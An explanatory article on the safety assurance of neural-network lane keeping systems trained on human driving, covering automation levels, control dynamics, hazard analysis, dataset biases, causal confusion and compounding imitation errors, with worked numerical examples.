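# Safety assurance of lane keeping systems that learn to steer from human driving

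## How a learned lane keeping system steers a car

A lane keeping system steers a car so that it stays in its lane. In a conventional system, engineers write the rules that turn painted lines into steering. A learned system instead uses a neural network, called a learned controller, which is trained on recordings of people driving and turns camera images into a steering command or a path to follow. Dean Pomerleau built an early learned controller, ALVINN, at Carnegie Mellon University in 1989. The chip maker NVIDIA applied the idea to public roads in 2015 and 2016, and comma.ai now ships openpilot, driver assistance software that steers production cars this way.

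Safety assurance means showing, by argument and evidence, that a system is safe enough for its intended use. Learned steering makes this harder because people rarely leave their lane, so recordings of their driving contain few examples of how to return to it. A network trained only on these recordings will let the car "slowly drift off the road", as Bojarski, Del Testa and colleagues (2016) wrote of NVIDIA's first road system in *End to End Learning for Self-Driving Cars*.

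### Who watches the road

Several functions with similar names do quite different things to the steering. The table follows the definitions in *Functional Safety Assessment of an Automated Lane Centering System* (Becker, Yount and colleagues, 2018), a study for NHTSA, the US road safety agency. The levels come from SAE International, an engineering standards body.

| Function | What it does | Who watches the road |
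|---|---|---|
| Lane departure warning | Alerts the driver near a lane line; does not steer | The driver |
| Lane keep assist | Steers briefly when the car nears a line; leaves the steering alone near the centre | The driver |
| Lane centring (Level 1, or Level 2 together with automatic speed control) | Steers continuously towards a reference path in the lane | The driver, at all times |
| Conditional automation (Level 3) | Does all the driving under some conditions | The system; the driver must be ready to take over on request |
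| High and full automation (Levels 4 and 5) | Does all the driving, under certain conditions (4) or everywhere (5) | The system |

SAE International's *J3016_202104 Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) excludes lane keep assist from its levels of driving automation because the system intervenes only for a moment and does not change what the driver has to do.

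The boundary between Level 2 and Level 3 is the one that matters for responsibility. A person using a lane centring system is still the driver, even though the system may steer for an hour without help. PAVE's *Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a public handout on the levels, says "You are driving" whenever these features are on, even with feet off the pedals and hands off the steering. The Congressional Research Service's *Safety Considerations for Automated Passenger Vehicles* (2025) likewise gives a driver using lane centring much the same responsibilities as a driver in a car with no automation. However, the levels describe the role that the design assigns, which people do not always perform, and a driver who stops watching the road is still assigned to watch it.

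### One cycle of the loop

A car 1.8 m wide is travelling at 30 m/s (108 km/h) in the centre of a lane 3.5 m wide. It has (3.5 − 1.8) / 2 = 0.85 m to spare on each side.

Each cycle starts with a camera image. NVIDIA's 2016 system processed 30 images a second, and at that rate the example car moves one metre between images. Software then crops and shrinks the image. A later NVIDIA version kept a strip of road 209 pixels wide and 65 high. The network, which had about 250,000 adjustable weights in the 2016 system, combines the pixel values layer by layer and outputs a steering command.

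Other software then turns this command into a request to the car's steering system. In the generic design that Becker and colleagues analysed, the request is for torque, or twisting force. The steering system weighs it against the torque from the driver's hands and requests from functions such as stability control. A manufacturer may cap the lane keeping system's torque, at 3 newton-metres for example, so that the driver can overpower it, but the cap can also keep the system from following sharper curves.

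The steering motor turns the front wheels, the car changes direction, and the camera moves with it, so the next image depends on the last command. This closed loop makes steering different from a task like sorting photographs, where mislabeling one picture does not change the next.

### Three designs

The oldest design uses a network (or simpler image processing) only to find the lane lines. A conventional controller then works out a reference path, usually the lane centre, and calculates a steering correction from the car's lateral offset and heading error. The lateral offset is the car's sideways distance from the lane centre in metres, and the heading error is the angle between the direction the car points and the direction of the lane. Engineers can inspect every stage, which helps anyone who has to argue that the system is safe.

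To train a network to find lane lines, someone has to label where they are. In *Imitation Learning* (2023), geohot remarks that lane lines "don't have a clear definition", whereas a simple sensor measures the steering angle. As comma.ai's founder he is hardly neutral, but worn paint and unmarked roads are fairly common. The company slowly stopped using the lines to steer. In *Autonomy* (2024), Schäfer, its head of autonomy, writes that the first release that could steer well without them came in March 2021, as an option, and that this became the default in July 2022. According to the release notes for *openpilot 0.11* (2026), the software still predicts lane lines, but only to draw them on the screen.

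A second design outputs curvature, which is one divided by the turning radius. NVIDIA chose this form in 2016 because it does not depend on the geometry of a particular car and because it behaves well on straight roads, where the radius is infinite but the curvature is simply zero. A bend with a radius of 1,000 m has a curvature of 0.001 per metre. To convert curvature into a wheel angle, engineers often use the kinematic bicycle model, which merges the two front wheels into one and the two rear wheels into another:

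curvature = tan(front wheel angle) / wheelbase

A car with a wheelbase of 2.7 m needs a front wheel angle of about 0.15 degrees to follow the 1,000 m radius bend. At motorway speed, good and bad steering differ by very small angles.

The third design outputs a path, and a separate controller steers the car along it. NVIDIA had moved to this design by 2020. The later version of its system, PilotNet, produces a three-dimensional path. In *The NVIDIA PilotNet Experiments*, Bojarski, Chen and colleagues (2020) trained it on paths of 100 points spaced one metre apart. The example car would cover such a path in a little over three seconds.

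They gave three reasons for abandoning what they call the steering angle. The same angle takes different cars along different paths, and even one car's path varies with its dynamics, the road surface and the sideways slope of the road. A system that ignores this may fail to stay centred. A single current command also gives no information about where the car will go next. And it is hard to combine with a separate system that detects obstacles, while a path can be laid over a map or an obstacle and compared. (Curvature, the form in the 2016 paper, deals with the car's geometry but with none of the rest.)

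comma.ai went the other way. Its software used to predict a path, and a separate optimiser turned that into motion the car could carry out. The optimiser needed careful tuning to be "just the right amount of aggressive", according to the notes for *openpilot 0.10* (2025), which removed the last of it. Since version 0.9.6 the network has predicted a desired curvature directly, and the notes for *openpilot 0.9.7* add that the network now also receives its own previous prediction as an input, which made the steering smoother.

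Two experienced teams reached opposite conclusions, but the choice between a path and a curvature as the network's output may matter less than either account suggests. Software with a model of the car can convert one into the other. *Addressing the Waypoint–Action Gap in End-to-End* (2026) does this with the bicycle model, so that networks with either output can be tested on the same benchmarks. The choice does determine where errors in the car model are corrected. If the network outputs a path, the controller can measure how far the car has strayed from it and adjust. If the network outputs a curvature, low-level controllers still have to make the car follow the command, which Schäfer concedes they do imperfectly, and the network must correct any remaining sideways error at the next image. In both designs, the network must still produce an output that leads the car back to the lane centre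 when it is off centre.

### Learning by copying

The basic training method is behaviour cloning: supervised learning that makes a network reproduce what a human driver did in each recorded situation. Loukkal (2021), in *Driving Among Flatmobiles*, describes it as learning a direct mapping from states to actions. For a network that outputs curvature, the state is an image and the action is the curvature the driver was steering at that moment. Training adjusts the weights to make this quantity, the mean squared error, as small as possible:

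L = (1/N) × Σ (network's curvature for image i − driver's curvature for image i)²

The sum runs over all N images. If the driver held 0.0010 per metre and the network's output is 0.0012, that image adds 0.0002², or 4 × 10⁻⁸, to the sum. Squaring makes one large error add more than several small ones with the same total. It also discards the sign, so an error of 0.0002 towards the lane line adds as much as one towards the centre. Because the formula doesn't include the edge of the lane, the error also adds the same amount whether the car has 80 cm to spare or 8 cm.

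The 2020 version of PilotNet uses the lane centre, as marked by human labellers, as its training target instead of the drivers' own paths, because copying those paths had led to poor results on the road.

The formula also treats the images as a fixed list, so the network's output for one image has no effect on the next. An open-loop test likewise compares the network's outputs with recorded human driving without letting them move the car. A closed-loop test lets the outputs move a real or simulated car, so errors change the later images. NVIDIA's 2016 simulator does this with recorded video. It gives the network the first frame and receives a steering command. It then uses a mathematical model of the vehicle to calculate where that command would have put the car, and shifts the next recorded frame to look as if the camera were there. The network receives the shifted frame, and the process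 repeats.

A network can do well in the first kind of test and badly in the second, because its own steering may bring the car into positions that the human drivers seldom occupied. This is one form of distribution shift, a difference between the situations in the training data and those the car encounters in use. Distribution shift can also have external causes, such as snow when the training data was all recorded in summer.

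### The car's sideways motion

Two equations describe how steering moves a car within its lane. Let y be the lateral offset, ψ the heading error in radians and v the speed, and count left as positive throughout. For small angles:

dy/dt = v × ψ

dψ/dt = v × (commanded curvature − road curvature)

According to the first, a car that points slightly to the left of the lane's direction moves left at a rate proportional to its speed. The second gives the rate at which the heading error changes. This error stays constant only when the commanded curvature matches the road's. Steering therefore changes the heading, which then changes the offset over time, and this delay is also why small errors can grow.

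Suppose the example car is centred on a straight road with a heading error of 1 degree (0.01745 radians), which few passengers would notice, and the controller commands zero curvature. The car moves sideways at 30 × 0.01745 = 0.52 m/s and crosses the 0.85 m margin in 0.85 / 0.52, or about 1.6 seconds, while travelling some 49 m down the road. The leading front corner reaches the line a few hundredths of a second sooner because the car sits at an angle.

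The equations assume that the car takes up the commanded curvature at once, but real steering lags, and any delay uses up part of those 1.6 seconds. In *Learning to Drive from a World Model*, Goff, Hogan and colleagues (2025) include a steering delay in the vehicle model they use to train comma.ai's controller.

### Hazards

Becker and colleagues worked out systematically what could go wrong with lane centring. In one of their two methods they took 24 functions of a generic system and asked of each what would happen if it failed, did too much or too little, worked intermittently, acted in the wrong direction, acted unasked or got stuck. That gave 153 malfunctions, of which 113 could lead to a hazard for the whole vehicle. After merging the results of both methods they had five hazards:

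- too little steering, so that the car leaves the lane
- too much steering, so that the system itself drives the car out of the lane, which includes overcorrection
- unexpected loss of lane centring, with no warning to the driver
- a muddled handover between driver and system
- interference with other systems in the vehicle

The list also applies to learned controllers, but the analysis behind it applies only partly. That analysis covers electronic malfunctions and expressly excludes perception errors with other causes, such as poor lighting. A learned controller can steer out of the lane even when its electronics work as specified.

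The first three hazards differ a good deal in how much time they leave. Drifting out takes 1.6 seconds in the case above, and longer if the heading error is smaller. Steering hard the wrong way is faster. If the car is centred on a straight road and the command jumps to the curvature of a 300 m bend, the sideways acceleration is v² × curvature = 900 / 300 = 3 m/s², and the car uses up the margin in about 0.75 seconds, plus the time the wheels take to turn.

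If steering is suddenly lost, how soon the car leaves its lane depends on the road. On a straight road, a well-aligned car may stay in its lane for several seconds. In a bend with a 1,000 m radius, it crosses the line after about 1.4 seconds if the wheels return to straight ahead. A conventional system that cannot find the lane lines can report this and hand back control. A network that outputs only a curvature has no equivalent signal unless engineers add one. When Bojarski and colleagues gave their 2016 network a picture of a forest with no road, the activity in its first layers was mostly noise, but the last layer of such a network still produces a steering command.

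## What recorded human driving teaches the network

A behaviour-cloned controller learns to steer from recordings of human driving. Engineers choose the drivers, roads and sensors, then decide which stretches of video to keep and which output to label as correct for each image. Some of the controller's habits come from the drivers, and others come from how the engineers selected and labelled the video.

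### From the drive to the training set

For NVIDIA's 2016 system, Bojarski and colleagues mounted three cameras behind the windscreen of a Lincoln or a Ford. They recorded time-stamped video along with the driver's steering angle, which they read from the car's internal data network. They asked drivers to stay fully attentive but otherwise drive as usual. By late March 2016 they had about 72 hours of driving. Most of it came from central New Jersey, with motorway stretches from four other states. The recordings included fog, snow, rain, darkness and low sun.

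The team labelled the video by road type, weather and what the driver was doing, then kept only the frames in which the driver was staying in a lane, discarding lane changes and turns. From the rest they took 10 images a second, because a higher rate would mostly have added near-copies. At 30 m/s, that is one image every three metres. Seventy-two hours of video at this rate would give 2.6 million images if none were discarded. The team also increased the share of images from curves, to counter a bias towards driving straight.

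The bias toward driving straight comes from the error formula. On a straight road the driver's curvature stays close to zero, so if most of the recordings show straight roads, a network that always outputs zero already has a low mean squared error. Adding more curves raises that network's error. Removing lane changes is also sensible, because a lane keeping system should not steer across the lines, but it removes one of the few situations in which an ordinary driver points the car noticeably away from the direction of the lane.

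From 2017 NVIDIA collected data on a much larger scale. Bojarski and colleagues reported in 2020 that the company used a fleet of Fords with 12 cameras, 3 laser scanners and 8 radars to record in the United States, Japan and Europe, on routes chosen for variety. Professional drivers did the driving that became training data. Human labellers cut the video into clips by manoeuvre (staying in lane, changing lane, merging, turning) and tagged things like wet surfaces, unmarked roads and swerves around obstacles.

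### How people hold a lane

In NVIDIA's recordings, the car's position typically varied around the lane centre with a standard deviation of 20 cm. The example car has 85 cm to spare on each side, or 4.25 standard deviations. If offsets followed a normal distribution, which is a rough assumption so far from the lane centre, the car would be more than half a metre off centre in about 1 image in 80. It would touch a line in about 1 image in 47,000, or about 55 in 2.6 million.

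The same team scored drivers on "precision", which falls by one percentage point for every centimetre of root-mean-square distance from the lane centre. Human drivers typically scored 66%, which corresponds to 34 cm. This is larger than the 20 cm figure because the root mean square includes any steady offset as well as the wandering. If both figures came from the same drives, the cars would have been about 27 cm to one side of the centre on average. The network scored about 80% in simulation, so it kept closer to the centre than people do.

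*Self-Perception Versus Objective Driving Behavior* (Haselberger, Schick and Müller, 2024) measured lane position in more detail. Its 62 participants drove the same 72 km circuit near Kempten in southern Germany in an instrumented Porsche and were told to drive normally. On straight roads they averaged within about 4 cm of the lane centre, with a spread of 24 cm, close to NVIDIA's figure. In bends on rural roads their average position moved 15 cm to the right.

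In Germany, the right is the side away from oncoming traffic. The researchers excluded every situation in which their sensors detected an oncoming vehicle, so the shift to the right looks like a general habit rather than a reaction to particular cars. For the same reason, the study cannot show how much further people move over when a lorry comes the other way. To explain the habit, the researchers cite earlier work in which drivers corrected a drift to the left sooner than a drift to the right.

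Most of the drivers also cut curves. For each additional 1 m/s² of sideways acceleration, men moved about 10 cm towards the inside of the bend on average, and women about 8 cm. Individuals ranged from 20 cm towards the inside to 9 cm towards the outside. Driving purely along the centre was uncommon. The bends were on rural roads and had radii below 500 m, making them sharper than most motorway bends. A co-driver in the car gave directions, which may have made people more careful than usual.

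Random wandering does little harm in training. If drivers steer slightly too far left in some images and slightly too far right in similar ones, the errors largely cancel. A habit that most drivers share does not cancel. A network that reproduced the 15 cm shift would leave the example car 70 cm on one side and 1 m on the other. That may be sensible beside oncoming traffic and pointless on a motorway, where the opposing traffic is behind a barrier, and the network can learn the difference only if the recordings contain enough of both. (With the lane centre as the training target, as in NVIDIA's later work, the question does not arise.)

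### When drivers choose differently

Cancelling is useful when drivers are all trying to do the same thing. When they are doing different things it can be dangerous. Suppose the example car approaches a motorway exit on the right, and in the recordings half the drivers carry on with a curvature of zero while half leave with a curvature of −0.002 per metre. If the images look the same, the network can give only one answer, c, and its average squared error is

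½ × c² + ½ × (c + 0.002)²

With an even split, the average squared error is smallest at c = −0.001, halfway between the two choices, where it is 0.000001, compared with 0.000002 for either of the valid answers. Training therefore favours a path that no driver took and that leads towards the barrier between the motorway and the exit. An uneven split can also produce an unsafe path. If nine drivers in ten carry on, the error is smallest at −0.0002 per metre, and a car that held this curvature for three seconds would move about 80 cm to the right, almost its entire margin.

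*Diffusion-2BC* (Machado and Antonelo, 2026) isolated this effect. Each network received a small picture containing up to five shapes and had to output a point inside any one of them. Networks trained with squared error missed the nearest shape by 4.02 units on average, compared with 0.61 to 0.68 for diffusion networks. A diffusion network refines random noise step by step into an answer, so it can give different valid answers on different tries.

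The researchers also tried a harder task, driving in the open-source simulator CARLA. They trained networks on an automated driver's routes through a town without giving them directions. At its best, the plain diffusion network averaged 52 distance units per run, compared with 125 for the squared-error network, which took the same path every time. At some stages of training, one run of the diffusion network ended after 5 units and another after 365. When the researchers added a squared-error output during training and removed it afterwards, the average rose to 305. Being able to represent several choices is not enough to drive well, and steering that varies at random between runs is of little use in a lane keeping system.

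NVIDIA's later network avoids the averaging in a more predictable way. It outputs seven paths at once: one for staying in the lane, two each for changing lanes to the left and to the right (one for each half of the manoeuvre), and one for each branch of a fork. During training, the network receives the labelled manoeuvre as an extra input, so it averages only over drivers making the same manoeuvre. On the road, a separate navigation system picks the path.

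In some cases, the image still contains too little information to tell two situations apart. Bojarski and colleagues found that the predicted path sometimes swerved just before an exit ramp, because distant ramps were barely visible at 209 by 65 pixels. They changed the cropping to give distant road more pixels, with up to eight times the vertical resolution at the top of the image. The new network drove past exits without swerving, and in simulation the average distance between failures rose by 50%.

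### Copying the last action

A single image does not show how fast the car is turning or drifting. Giving the network several past images, or its last steering command, can supply this information, but in imitation learning it often makes the driving worse.

If a driver entering the 1,000 m bend from a straight takes two seconds to build up the curvature of 0.001 per metre, then at 30 images a second the curvature changes by only about 0.000017 per metre from one image to the next. A network that ignored the road and repeated the driver's previous curvature would have a squared error of about 3 × 10⁻¹⁰ per image, less than a hundredth of the squared error of a network that steered by the road and was off by 0.0002 per metre. Copying would therefore score very well on the recordings. In use, however, the network would be copying its own previous command. If that command was zero on the straight,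 it would stay at zero and the car would not turn into the bend.

The general name for this problem is causal confusion. The network learns to rely on something that accompanies the driver's action instead of what caused it. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the example of a dashboard light that comes on whenever the driver brakes. A network whose input includes the light may learn to brake when the light is on. That rule fits the recordings perfectly but is useless on the road, because the light comes on only once the car is already braking.

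The researchers trained pairs of identical networks on the same demonstrations of simple control tasks and video games. One network in each pair also received the demonstrator's previous action, which appeared in the games as a small number in the corner of the screen. All the networks predicted held-out demonstrations almost perfectly. When the networks performed the tasks themselves, those given the previous action needed many more demonstrations to reach the same score, or never reached it. In Pong, the network given the previous action had a lower prediction error but played worse.

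In an earlier experiment, Wang and colleagues tested driving networks in *Grand Theft Auto V*, a game with realistic graphics. A network that received the car's recent path as an input predicted recorded driving better than one without it. But when it drove in the game, it covered about half the distance (145 against 269) and needed more than twice as many interventions (2.9 against 1.3). It also had nearly twice as many collisions, though the number varied a lot between runs.

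Wen, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories*, identified two conditions for a network to learn to copy its previous action. The demonstrator's actions must change slowly, and the network must be able to work out the previous action from its inputs. They measured copying in six simulated robot tasks by training a second network to predict each action from the nine before it. In every task, the imitator's actions were easier to predict than the demonstrator's. For a one-legged hopping robot, the prediction error was one-eighth as large. Some imitators never started moving because they had just been standing still.

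Lane keeping meets the first condition almost by definition, and the second whenever the network receives input from more than one moment. Withholding the steering command does not help much because, as *Keyframe-Focused Visual Imitation Learning* (2021) notes, networks commonly learn to recover past actions from a series of observations. NVIDIA's 2016 network worked from single images, so it had little to copy. comma.ai's current network receives its own previous prediction, so the conditions for copying are present in production cars. However, the company also trains its network in simulation, where such copying has consequences.

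Several remedies exist. Wen and colleagues trained an opposing network to recover the previous action from the imitator's internal features, and penalised the imitator when those features revealed more about that action than the next action requires. *Versatile Behavior Diffusion for Generalized Traffic Agent Simulation* (2024) takes a blunter approach with simulated road users, hiding half of the past motion at random during training and all of it in use. This improved every measure in closed-loop simulation, while the version with the full history sped up and slowed down too much. However, the network also loses any useful information in the past motion.

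The problem can be detected only by letting the network steer, because a copying network also has low prediction error on held-out recordings. *Resolving Copycat Problems in Visual Imitation Learning via Residual Action Prediction* (2022) describes the typical sign as poor driving despite low error on both training and held-out data.

### Wrong labels

Mistakes by the people who label the data also affect the steering. NVIDIA's team noticed that the path their network predicted sometimes jiggled from one image to the next. The car still drove reasonably well because a heavy vehicle smooths out quick changes, but its overall performance suffered. The team eventually traced the jitter to mislabelled training data, and removing the bad labels made the path steadier and improved the scores.

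The team found that a few mislabelled clips of critical moments could cause unexpected failures, and built a "bad apples" tool to find them. A trained network runs over newly labelled video and flags places where its path differs strongly from the label, and the most experienced labellers check those places. The team then adds new data in small portions, trains a preliminary network after each, and investigates any drop in performance. This routine is sensible, but it will miss mistakes that labellers have made consistently, because the trained network will have learned them and its path will agree with the wrong labels.

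A few bad labels can have a large effect when the network is trained on squared error. A lane change labeled "staying in lane" produces errors many times larger than ordinary steering noise, and squaring increases the difference. Such a clip also brings back the averaging that the separate paths were meant to prevent.

### Choosing drivers and frames

Networks can learn poorly from good driving when the driver reacts to something the camera can't see clearly. In *Hidden Biases of End-to-End Driving Datasets*, Zimmerlin, Beißwenger and colleagues (2024) trained networks in CARLA on the driving of a rule-based program with access to everything in the simulation. By default, the program slowed down for pedestrians about to step out from behind a parked car, before the camera could see them properly. The researchers changed it to brake later and harder, stopping about 4 metres from a pedestrian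 in plain view, so that the recordings showed the reason for braking. The program hit pedestrians at the same rate as before, but networks trained on the new recordings hit about a quarter as many.

The result concerns speed in a simulator, but the principle also applies to steering. A human driver may move over because of a motorcycle in the mirror, or take a familiar bend differently because of a pothole that is not yet in view. A network with only a forward camera is given the steering but not the reason for it, and can at best treat that steering as noise.

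Zimmerlin and colleagues also examined how much weight each kind of frame should get. A common practice is to give rare categories more weight than frequent ones. Removing these weights from the speed prediction raised their driving score from 82 to 85. The weights had given the least influence to braking, the most frequent category, which included emergency stops as well as a lot of waiting at red lights.

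This is a problem for the practice of favouring curves. Straight road is also a frequent and mostly uneventful category, but it contains some of the most valuable frames, those in which a driver notices a drift and steers back. Although NVIDIA changed the mix of frames rather than the weights in the error formula, the effect on the average is much the same. Favouring curves may still be the right choice, even though it gives these corrections less influence.

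Zimmerlin and colleagues kept every frame in which the target speed changed by more than 0.1 m/s from the previous frame, or the direction to some point on the target path changed by more than 0.5 degrees. They also kept a random 14% of the other frames. This halved the data, and with twice as many passes through it, the network scored slightly better on a public benchmark than with the full data (5.6 against 5.2). For motorway lane keeping, the angle threshold would have to be smaller. At 10 frames a second, a driver who corrects a 1-degree heading error over one second changes direction by only 0.1 degrees per frame, so most of these corrections would be discarded.

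In *PersonaDrive*, Srewa, Iddamsetty and colleagues (2026) had 15 people drive routes in a simulator three times each, with instructions to drive conservatively, neutrally or aggressively. Their average speeds were 9.8, 13.2 and 17.5 mph. The researchers' network looks up two recorded moments in the chosen style that resemble the current scene and uses them as examples. The researchers trained the look-up on only every fifth stored frame, because near-identical neighbouring frames would otherwise have dominated. The network's speed rose by 20% from the conservative to the aggressive setting, against 79% for the people. The routes were different, so the figures are not strictly comparable, but the network seems to have learned the direction of the difference and only part of its size.

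Without such a mechanism, a network averages the steering of the drivers it learns from. Dong, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *Driving Like Yourself* that most systems of this kind learn a single average style, and they recorded 50 drivers for 55 hours on the same simulated routes to study what is lost as a result. Averaging may matter a good deal for comfort, but it is mostly harmless for staying in the lane, since the average of one driver who cuts a bend and another who runs wide is a path closer to the centre. It is a safety problem only where the path between two drivers' choices is unsafe.

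### What more data changes

More recordings help most with random errors and unfamiliar situations. Wadekar, Schwartz and colleagues (2021), in *Towards End-to-End Deep Learning for Autonomous Racing*, trained a network of NVIDIA's 2016 design on a simulated oval. With 10 laps of training data it could complete five laps at 30 mph, and with 65 laps it could drive at 70 mph. But on several occasions additional laps made the driving worse, because the new recordings contained bad habits that someone first had to find and remove. Training only on laps along the ideal line also failed, because the car typically crashed as soon as it left that line slightly. The team therefore also recorded driving near the edges and back towards the middle.

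More training data can make a network drive worse. In *Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving*, Codevilla, López and colleagues (2019) trained networks on 2, 10, 50 and 100 hours of driving by an automated driver in the CARLA simulator. The networks trained on 10 hours did best in most tests, particularly in dense traffic and in a town and weather they had not seen. The additional hours repeated the same few situations in one small town, so the networks fitted those better at the expense of others.

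The car often failed to start again after stopping, and this failure grew steadily with the amount of training data. A car that is standing still in one recorded image is nearly always standing still in the next, so the network, which received the car's speed as an input, learned to link low speed with not accelerating. More data with the same pattern strengthens the wrong link. Codevilla and colleagues call this failure the inertia problem, and it is another case of causal confusion. Training the network to also predict the car's speed from the image reduced the problem but did not remove it.

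They also trained the same network 12 times on the same data, changing only the random starting weights and the order of the examples. They reported a variation in success rate of 23% on empty roads, the closest of their tests to plain lane keeping, and 42% in dense traffic. Starting from weights already trained to recognise ordinary photographs cut this to 4% on empty roads, but only to 38% in traffic. Two networks that differed only in the random seed failed in different ways: one ran into other cars more often, and the other kept stopping for no reason. In one comparison with other methods, the researchers used the best of five runs. A test result therefore applies only to one particular set of weights, and a manufacturer that retrains on identical data has a new controller to test.

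Bojarski and colleagues saw a different limit with real recordings. Performance often improved with more data up to a point and then flattened. This could mean that the network was too small, which engineers can easily check by trying a larger one. Often the cause was corrupt data, and after the team removed it, performance rose again before flattening at a higher level.

Even clean recordings contain little off-centre driving, and adding more hours of ordinary driving would not raise its share. By the rough calculation above, ten times as many hours would contain about 550 images of a car touching a line instead of 55. But the total number of images would grow to 26 million, so these images would still make up 1 in 47,000 of the terms in the sum that training minimises.

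## Why small steering errors grow

comma.ai explains the problem with a thought experiment. A driver on a long, straight motorway is perfectly centred in the lane and will most likely carry straight on, so a network trained on the recording will predict a straight path. Now suppose the car is 10 cm to one side. The driver's most likely path is still straight, because few people bother to correct 10 cm. A network that copies people faithfully therefore also carries straight on. When wind or steering lag moves the car another 10 cm, the network carries straight on from there, and the car never returns.

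The lateral offset appears on neither right-hand side of the two equations of motion given earlier, so a car that a gust has moved 10 cm to the left stays there until something steers it back. *Stability-Aware Imitation Learning from Model Predictive Control for Autonomous Vehicle Lateral Control* (Vu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) uses a fuller model that includes tyre forces, and no term in that model depends on the offset either.

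### Two gaps in the recordings

The recordings very rarely show some situations, such as the car touching a lane line, and may never show others, such as the car pointing 5 degrees away from the lane. In these situations the network has to extrapolate, and its output could be almost anything.

The car is often off centre in the recordings. If its offset has a standard deviation of 20 cm, it is at least 10 cm off centre in about 60% of the images. The network trains on all of these, but in most of them the driver goes straight instead of steering back to the centre.

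People often treat the two problems as one. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) describes both as covariate shift, a kind of distribution shift, though it notes that even perfect imitation of imperfect demonstrations can perform badly. The remedies differ. Images from unusual positions address the first problem, but they help with the second only if each image is labelled with steering that returns the car to the centre. The missing corrections also tend to affect the car first, because it drifts through familiar positions before it reaches unfamiliar ones.

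### A constant error in the example car

Suppose the learned controller commands 0.0001 per metre too much curvature to the left on a straight road. That is a front wheel angle of about 0.015 degrees, and it adds only 10⁻⁸ per image to the squared error. If the controller responds to neither offset nor heading error, the sideways acceleration is 30² × 0.0001 = 0.09 m/s², and the offset after t seconds is

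offset = ½ × 0.09 × t²

The car is 4.5 cm off centre after one second and 18 cm after two. After about 4.3 seconds, 130 m down the road, it has drifted the full 0.85 m.

Now let the controller respond to its position:

commanded curvature = road curvature + 0.0001 − k × offset − d × heading error

The number k is the gain on the offset. With k = 0.001, each metre of offset adds a curvature of 0.001 per metre towards the centre. The car settles where this correction cancels the curvature error of 0.0001 per metre, which is 0.0001 / 0.001 = 0.1 m, or 10 cm, off centre. The term with d damps the motion by straightening the car as it approaches that position. Setting d to 2√k, here 0.063, is just enough to prevent overshoot.

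| Curvature per metre of offset (k) | Curvature per radian of heading error (d) | Effect of the constant error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | Crosses the line after 4.3 seconds |
| 0 | 0.063 | Drifts at about 5 cm/s and crosses the line after about 18 seconds |
| 0.001 | 0 | Swings between 0 and 20 cm off centre; any steering delay makes the swings grow |
| 0.001 | 0.063 | Settles 10 cm off centre |
| −0.001 (away from the centre) | 0.063 | Moves away ever faster and crosses the line after about 6 seconds |

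The driver in comma.ai's thought experiment is closest to the second row of the table, keeping the car parallel to the lane but ignoring small offsets. The gain does not have to be exact. Halving it would leave the car 20 cm off centre, which is still safe. But if the gain is below about 0.00012, the car will settle beyond the lane line.

### Why well-centred driving teaches a weak correction

Behaviour cloning has to estimate this gain from recorded steering, in which the response to offset is small. If k = 0.001 and the offsets have a standard deviation of 20 cm, the corrections have a standard deviation of 0.0002 per metre. A network that left them out would add 4 × 10⁻⁸ to its mean squared error, whereas missing a bend of 1,000 m radius would add 10⁻⁶, or 25 times as much. Recordings of a driver who keeps closer to the centre contain even less information about the gain. If the offsets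 have a standard deviation of only 5 cm, leaving out the corrections adds 2.5 × 10⁻⁹ to the error.

In ordinary linear regression, the uncertainty in the estimated gain is roughly

(standard deviation of the driver's other steering) / (standard deviation of the offset × √N)

where N is the number of independent images. Reducing the spread of offsets from 20 cm to 5 cm therefore means that the same precision takes 16 times as many images. Images a tenth of a second apart are far from independent, so the real N is much smaller than the number of frames.

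More recordings reduce this uncertainty, but they do not remove a second problem. The network has to estimate the offset from pixels. If its estimate is typically wrong by 10 cm, training on squared error shrinks the gain by the factor

spread² / (spread² + error²)

A spread of 20 cm gives a factor of 0.8, which does little harm. A spread of 5 cm gives a factor of 0.2, so a driver's gain of 0.001 becomes 0.0002 and the example car settles 50 cm off centre. Statisticians call this regression dilution, and recording more hours of driving does not remove it.

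The recordings also contain the drivers' mistakes alongside their corrections. Suppose a driver weaves gently from side to side once every 20 seconds at 30 m/s. The equations of motion then fix the curvature at every moment:

curvature = −(2π / (20 × 30))² × offset = −0.00011 × offset

Heading error does not appear, because the driver steers into heading errors as often as out of them. A network that reproduced this weaving perfectly would have a weak gain and no damping. With the constant error of 0.0001 it would leave the lane after 4.8 seconds, only half a second later than a controller with no feedback at all. (Real recordings retain a little damping, because the steering wheel moves slightly before the car does.)

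Vu and colleagues measure steering errors by their consequences instead of by squared error. Their expert is a model predictive controller, a program that repeatedly calculates the best steering over a short period ahead. For each command the network proposes, they make the expert start with that command and then steer as well as it can. The network's error is how much worse the result is than if the expert had also chosen the first command, so two equally large steering errors can count very differently. They also restrict training to networks for which they can prove that the car returns to its path.

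This approach directly addresses the gain problem, and the team tested it on a physical vehicle. But it needs an expert with an explicit cost function, which a human driver does not have. The proof also assumes the offset and heading error are already measured, so it does not cover a network that has to estimate them from a camera image.

### How the cost grows over a long drive

Ross and Bagnell (2010) showed in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* that the total performance gap between an imitator and its expert can grow with the square of the number of decisions.

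Suppose a drive consists of T decisions, each with a loss between 0 and 1. In situations that the expert encounters, the network chooses a different action from the expert with probability ε. If mistakes had no effect on later situations, the expected number of mistakes would be Tε.

Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning*, give a short argument for the faster growth. The probability that the first mistake comes at decision t is ε(1 − ε)^(t−1), which is at most ε. Suppose the car is completely lost from then on and pays the full cost for each of the remaining T − t + 1 decisions. Adding up the possibilities gives

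extra cost ≤ ε × (T + (T − 1) + … + 1) = ε × T(T + 1)/2 ≤ ε × T²

At 30 decisions a second, a one-minute drive has 1,800 decisions. If ε is one in a million, the middle expression comes to about 1.6 lost decisions for that drive and about 162 for a ten-minute drive. A drive ten times as long therefore has about a hundred times as many lost decisions.

Rajaraman and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, any learning method falls short of the expert by an amount at least proportional to S × T² / N, where S is the number of distinct situations, T is the number of steps in a drive, and N is the number of recorded drives. This holds even if the learner can query the expert while driving. In a situation it has never met, the learner has no information about what the expert would do or where its own actions would lead. If it has an accurate model of where actions lead, the growth falls to T^1.5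 or slower.

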